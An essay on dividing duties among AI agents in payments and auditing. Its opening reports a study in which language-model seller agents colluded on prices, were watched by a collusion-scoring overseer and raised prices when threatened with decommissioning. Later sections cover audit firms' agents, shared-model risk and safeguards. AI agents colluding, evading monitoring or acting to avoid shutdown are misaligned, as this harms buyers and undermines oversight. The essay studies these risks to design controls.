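Sellers coordinated more when they could send messages, judging by another model's scores of the plans they wrote each round. Their asking prices stayed above $90 and moved closer together. They didn't earn more, because they sold less. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests they made roughly 43 sales with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150.

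Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. The mixed group of sellers had the highest average profit, although the margins of error overlap so much that the true order could be different. Its average price fell between those of the two single-model groups. The choice of model did matter, since Claude sellers were more willing than GPT-4.1 sellers to compromise with buyers.

The overseer read the sellers' messages and scored them for collusion. The sellers' instructions warned that colluders would lose their trading licences. Prices fell, but the warning may not have been the cause, because the researchers also limited the sellers' messages to five characters after the overseer found serious collusion. In the pressure condition, the chief executive told each seller in a message that it would be decommissioned if its profit margins weren't healthy. Prices rose to about $96, and adding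 the overseer barely changed them.

Both threats were just text in a prompt, and no seller had a licence that could be revoked. But instructions can still make an agent behave as if it had a motive. If the furniture maker presses both its payments agent and its checking agent to clear bills quickly, it gives them the same reason to let doubtful ones through, so the checking agent's instructions shouldn't include a speed target.

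The study covered only two models, both now well behind the best, and its sellers had an obvious incentive to cooperate. A payments agent and a checking agent have no such incentive unless someone's instructions create one. Still, the problem isn't confined to simulations. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that had adopted pricing software not based on language models. Margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers, even though the programs could not communicate directly.

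A company whose pricing agents collude usually profits from it, so it has little reason to investigate. Reid and colleagues therefore want marketplaces to watch for prices that move together and to be able to suspend the agents involved. When agents in a payment system collude, the company is the victim, so it has much more reason to investigate.

### Agents in audit firms

Auditing has some of the strictest rules on separate roles, and the large firms are adopting agents quickly. According to the business journalist Christopher Alkan, EY's audit platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of accounting entries a year. EY handed part of that work to agents in April 2026. The agents can help assign tasks, raise review notes, send requests to clients and answer questions with cited sources. EY planned to add agents later that year to gather evidence and prepare working papers, and it expects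 agents to support every stage of an audit by 2028.

Its competitors have similar plans. KPMG has built agents into its Clara platform, Deloitte launched its Zora platform in 2025, and PwC has promised to use AI at every stage of its 2026 audits.

The main attraction is that a machine can read every entry, while a human team would read only a sample. In DeAngelo's terms, this should raise the chance that an auditor finds a misstatement, but it does not make the auditor more willing to report one, because the client still pays the firm.

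Agents also create a new division-of-duties problem inside the audit. If one model prepares a working paper and writes the review notes on it, the review is less independent than it looks. EY tests its agents before release, monitors them for changes in behaviour and leaves the decisions to human auditors. But Marc Welters, who chairs the Dutch association of IT auditors, expects junior staff to review machine-made findings instead of doing the reconciliations and document checks that used to train them. Without that training, they may struggle to notice when an agent has done the work badly.

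The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published guidance on these tools in March 2026. ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit* describes the three kinds of risk it covers:

- The tool's output is wrong. For example, an agent misses a penalty clause in a contract.
- The output is right but the auditor misuses it, perhaps by treating a list of unusual payments as a list of every possible fraud.
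- The firm's method breaks auditing standards, for instance by letting the tool's answer replace evidence that the standards require.

The firm and the partner in charge of the audit remain fully responsible whichever tool they use. It is important that an identifiable person can be held to account, but a partner can't catch an omission if nobody shows it to her.

### EY's inspection results

EY's inspection results in the United States look like good news for AI in auditing. PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 46% of the EY audits they examined in 2022, 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. The 2025 findings concerned three audits, according to EY's *Our commitment to audit quality*. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that inspectors looked at revenue in 42 of the firm's audits and found one deficiency. EY called the improvement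 a "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

The other large firms improved in the same year. PwC's rate fell from 16% to 9% and KPMG's from 20% to 13%. Deloitte's fell from 14% to 5% according to CFO Dive, or to 9% according to Jenkins (2026), in *AI*.

The improvement in the Big Four's inspection results is very unlikely to be due to chance. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of a random improvement at 1 in 6,000 for EY and 1 in 14,000 for the four firms together. The remaining explanations are a change in how the firms audit, how inspectors inspect, or how strict the regulator wants to be. A simultaneous improvement at all four firms is consistent with a more lenient regulator, but also with four competitors buying similar technology.

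EY's audit quality improved after a multi-year effort to standardise its work, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains*. EY had also dropped dozens of audit clients and set up central support teams. The results provide almost no evidence about AI agents because, as Jenkins notes, they came before the generative and agentic tools that EY introduced in 2026.

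Even if AI did cause a fall, audits might not be better, because inspectors mostly look at the evidence on file and software is good at making sure every form is filled in. Restatements in later years would be a better test of audit quality.

### When auditor and client use the same model

Suppose a retailer's accounting agent reads a lease and wrongly treats it as a simple rental, which keeps a large debt out of the accounts. The auditor's agent runs on the same model, reads the same lease and makes the same mistake. The auditor owns no shares in the retailer, sells it no consulting and didn't design its systems, so the usual independence questions would not reveal this problem.

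The nearest guidance covers a slightly different case. In June 2026 the CCAB, a group of accountancy bodies, issued a draft statement on AI ethics that warns of a self-review threat when a firm uses an AI system it helped to design. In its account of the draft and the FRC's guidance, ACCA doesn't mention an auditor and a client that both rent a model from an outside company. In the United States, Sarbanes-Oxley already bars auditors from designing an audit client's financial information systems. That ban would probably cover an agent the auditor built to keep the client's ledger, but it doesn't address a model that both of them bought.

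*AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the AICPA is examining how technology and private equity affect independence. Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member, thinks the AICPA should hear more from technology companies. These companies know how their products work, but they would also benefit from rules that let an auditor and its clients buy the same product.

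Some overlap between auditors and clients is normal. They have always used the same spreadsheets and accounting textbooks, and many finance directors trained at audit firms. A shared model raises more concern because, unlike a spreadsheet, it can decide whether a contract is a lease, and its copies may all misread a clause in the same way, which people who learned from the same textbook don't do.

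A complete ban would be hard to follow because there are few leading models and a large audit firm has thousands of clients. A more practical rule would require auditors to ask which models produced a client's figures. For the judgements that matter most, they could use a different model or have a person read the documents first. Auditors should choose the second model by testing it, as the hospital should with its screening model.

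It is more worrying if the AI supplier is also an audit client. The audit firm would rely every day on a company whose accounts it has to judge, and a dispute could cost the firm much more than one audit fee. The firm could protect itself by keeping a second supplier ready, so that no client could threaten to stop its other work by withdrawing its AI.

### Can AI audit itself?

In *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why*, published in Accounting Today in May 2026, Jim Germer argued that AI developers certify themselves, which the accounting profession stopped companies from doing after the crash of 1929. An auditor must be independent, have full access to the records and apply a standard that someone else has set. Germer thinks AI fails all three requirements. The developer decides what "reliable" means, trains the model to meet that definition, tests it and reports the result.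 An accountant who signs work that a model helped produce is then liable if it is wrong.

Davis (2026) responded in June in *'AI cannot audit itself'*. Germer's argument has weak points. Outside researchers can test models without the developer's help, and many of the studies of leaked secrets and sponsored flights compared models from competing companies. An auditor can also check a particular answer, by recalculating a figure or reading the contract, without certifying the whole system. Germer quotes chatbots' statements that users can't fully verify their reliability, but he also argues that a model's statements about itself are only unaudited claims.

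His points about access and standards are stronger. Outsiders usually can't inspect the data behind a closed model, and one research group's test doesn't set a pass mark that everyone accepts. Omissions are especially hard to catch, because an auditor who recalculates every figure in a report still won't see the tax debt that the model left out. She would need to test the model on files where she already knows the answer.

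Accountants have their own interest in this debate because, as Alkan reports, audit firms are developing services to review and eventually certify their clients' AI systems. A firm that advised a client on its agents and then certified them would repeat the conflict of interest that Congress tried to end in 2002.

### How strictly to divide agents

Some of the oldest financial controls work better on AI agents than on people. Compulsory leave interrupts a clerk's cover-up perhaps once a year, but a company can give its payments work to a fresh instance every morning. With no memory of the day before, that instance will have no earlier misconduct to cover up. The company can also log every action, which few employees would tolerate, and withdraw a permission as soon as a task ends. It can test the checking agent on a thousand planted errors, which would tire or offend a human checker.

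One argument against relying on such divisions is that the agents have too much in common. Reid and colleagues point out that one flaw can appear in every instance at once, which wouldn't happen among people who think for themselves. Agents also work so fast that an error can spread before anyone steps in. A clerk who helps a thief risks her job, and an accountant risks her licence and perhaps prison. Dismissal and legal liability can't deter an agent, whose identity may last only as long as its task.

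A company can reduce some of these dangers without adding agents. The furniture maker could update its payments agent one month and its checking agent the next, so that if the payments agent received a bad update, the checking agent would still be running the older version of the model. It could also have its bank hold payments to new vendors for a day. The law can still punish Maria and whoever controls the checking agent, as long as the company has recorded what each is responsible for.

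Dividing work among more agents also creates more chances for error. Reid and colleagues cite one study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between the agents. In another, a planning agent, a working agent and a critic handled each task in turn. A bad plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small share of the errors that reached them. Having a fourth or fifth agent handle a payment could therefore create more mistakes than it catches, particularly if all the agents run on one model.

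How strictly a company divides duties among agents should depend on what a mistake or theft would cost. For a $40 stationery order, one agent with a spending limit enforced by the bank is probably enough. For a $400,000 payment to a new vendor, the company should have separate accounts and owners for the agents, a checker that gets its evidence from outside, and a person with time to phone the vendor before the money is sent.
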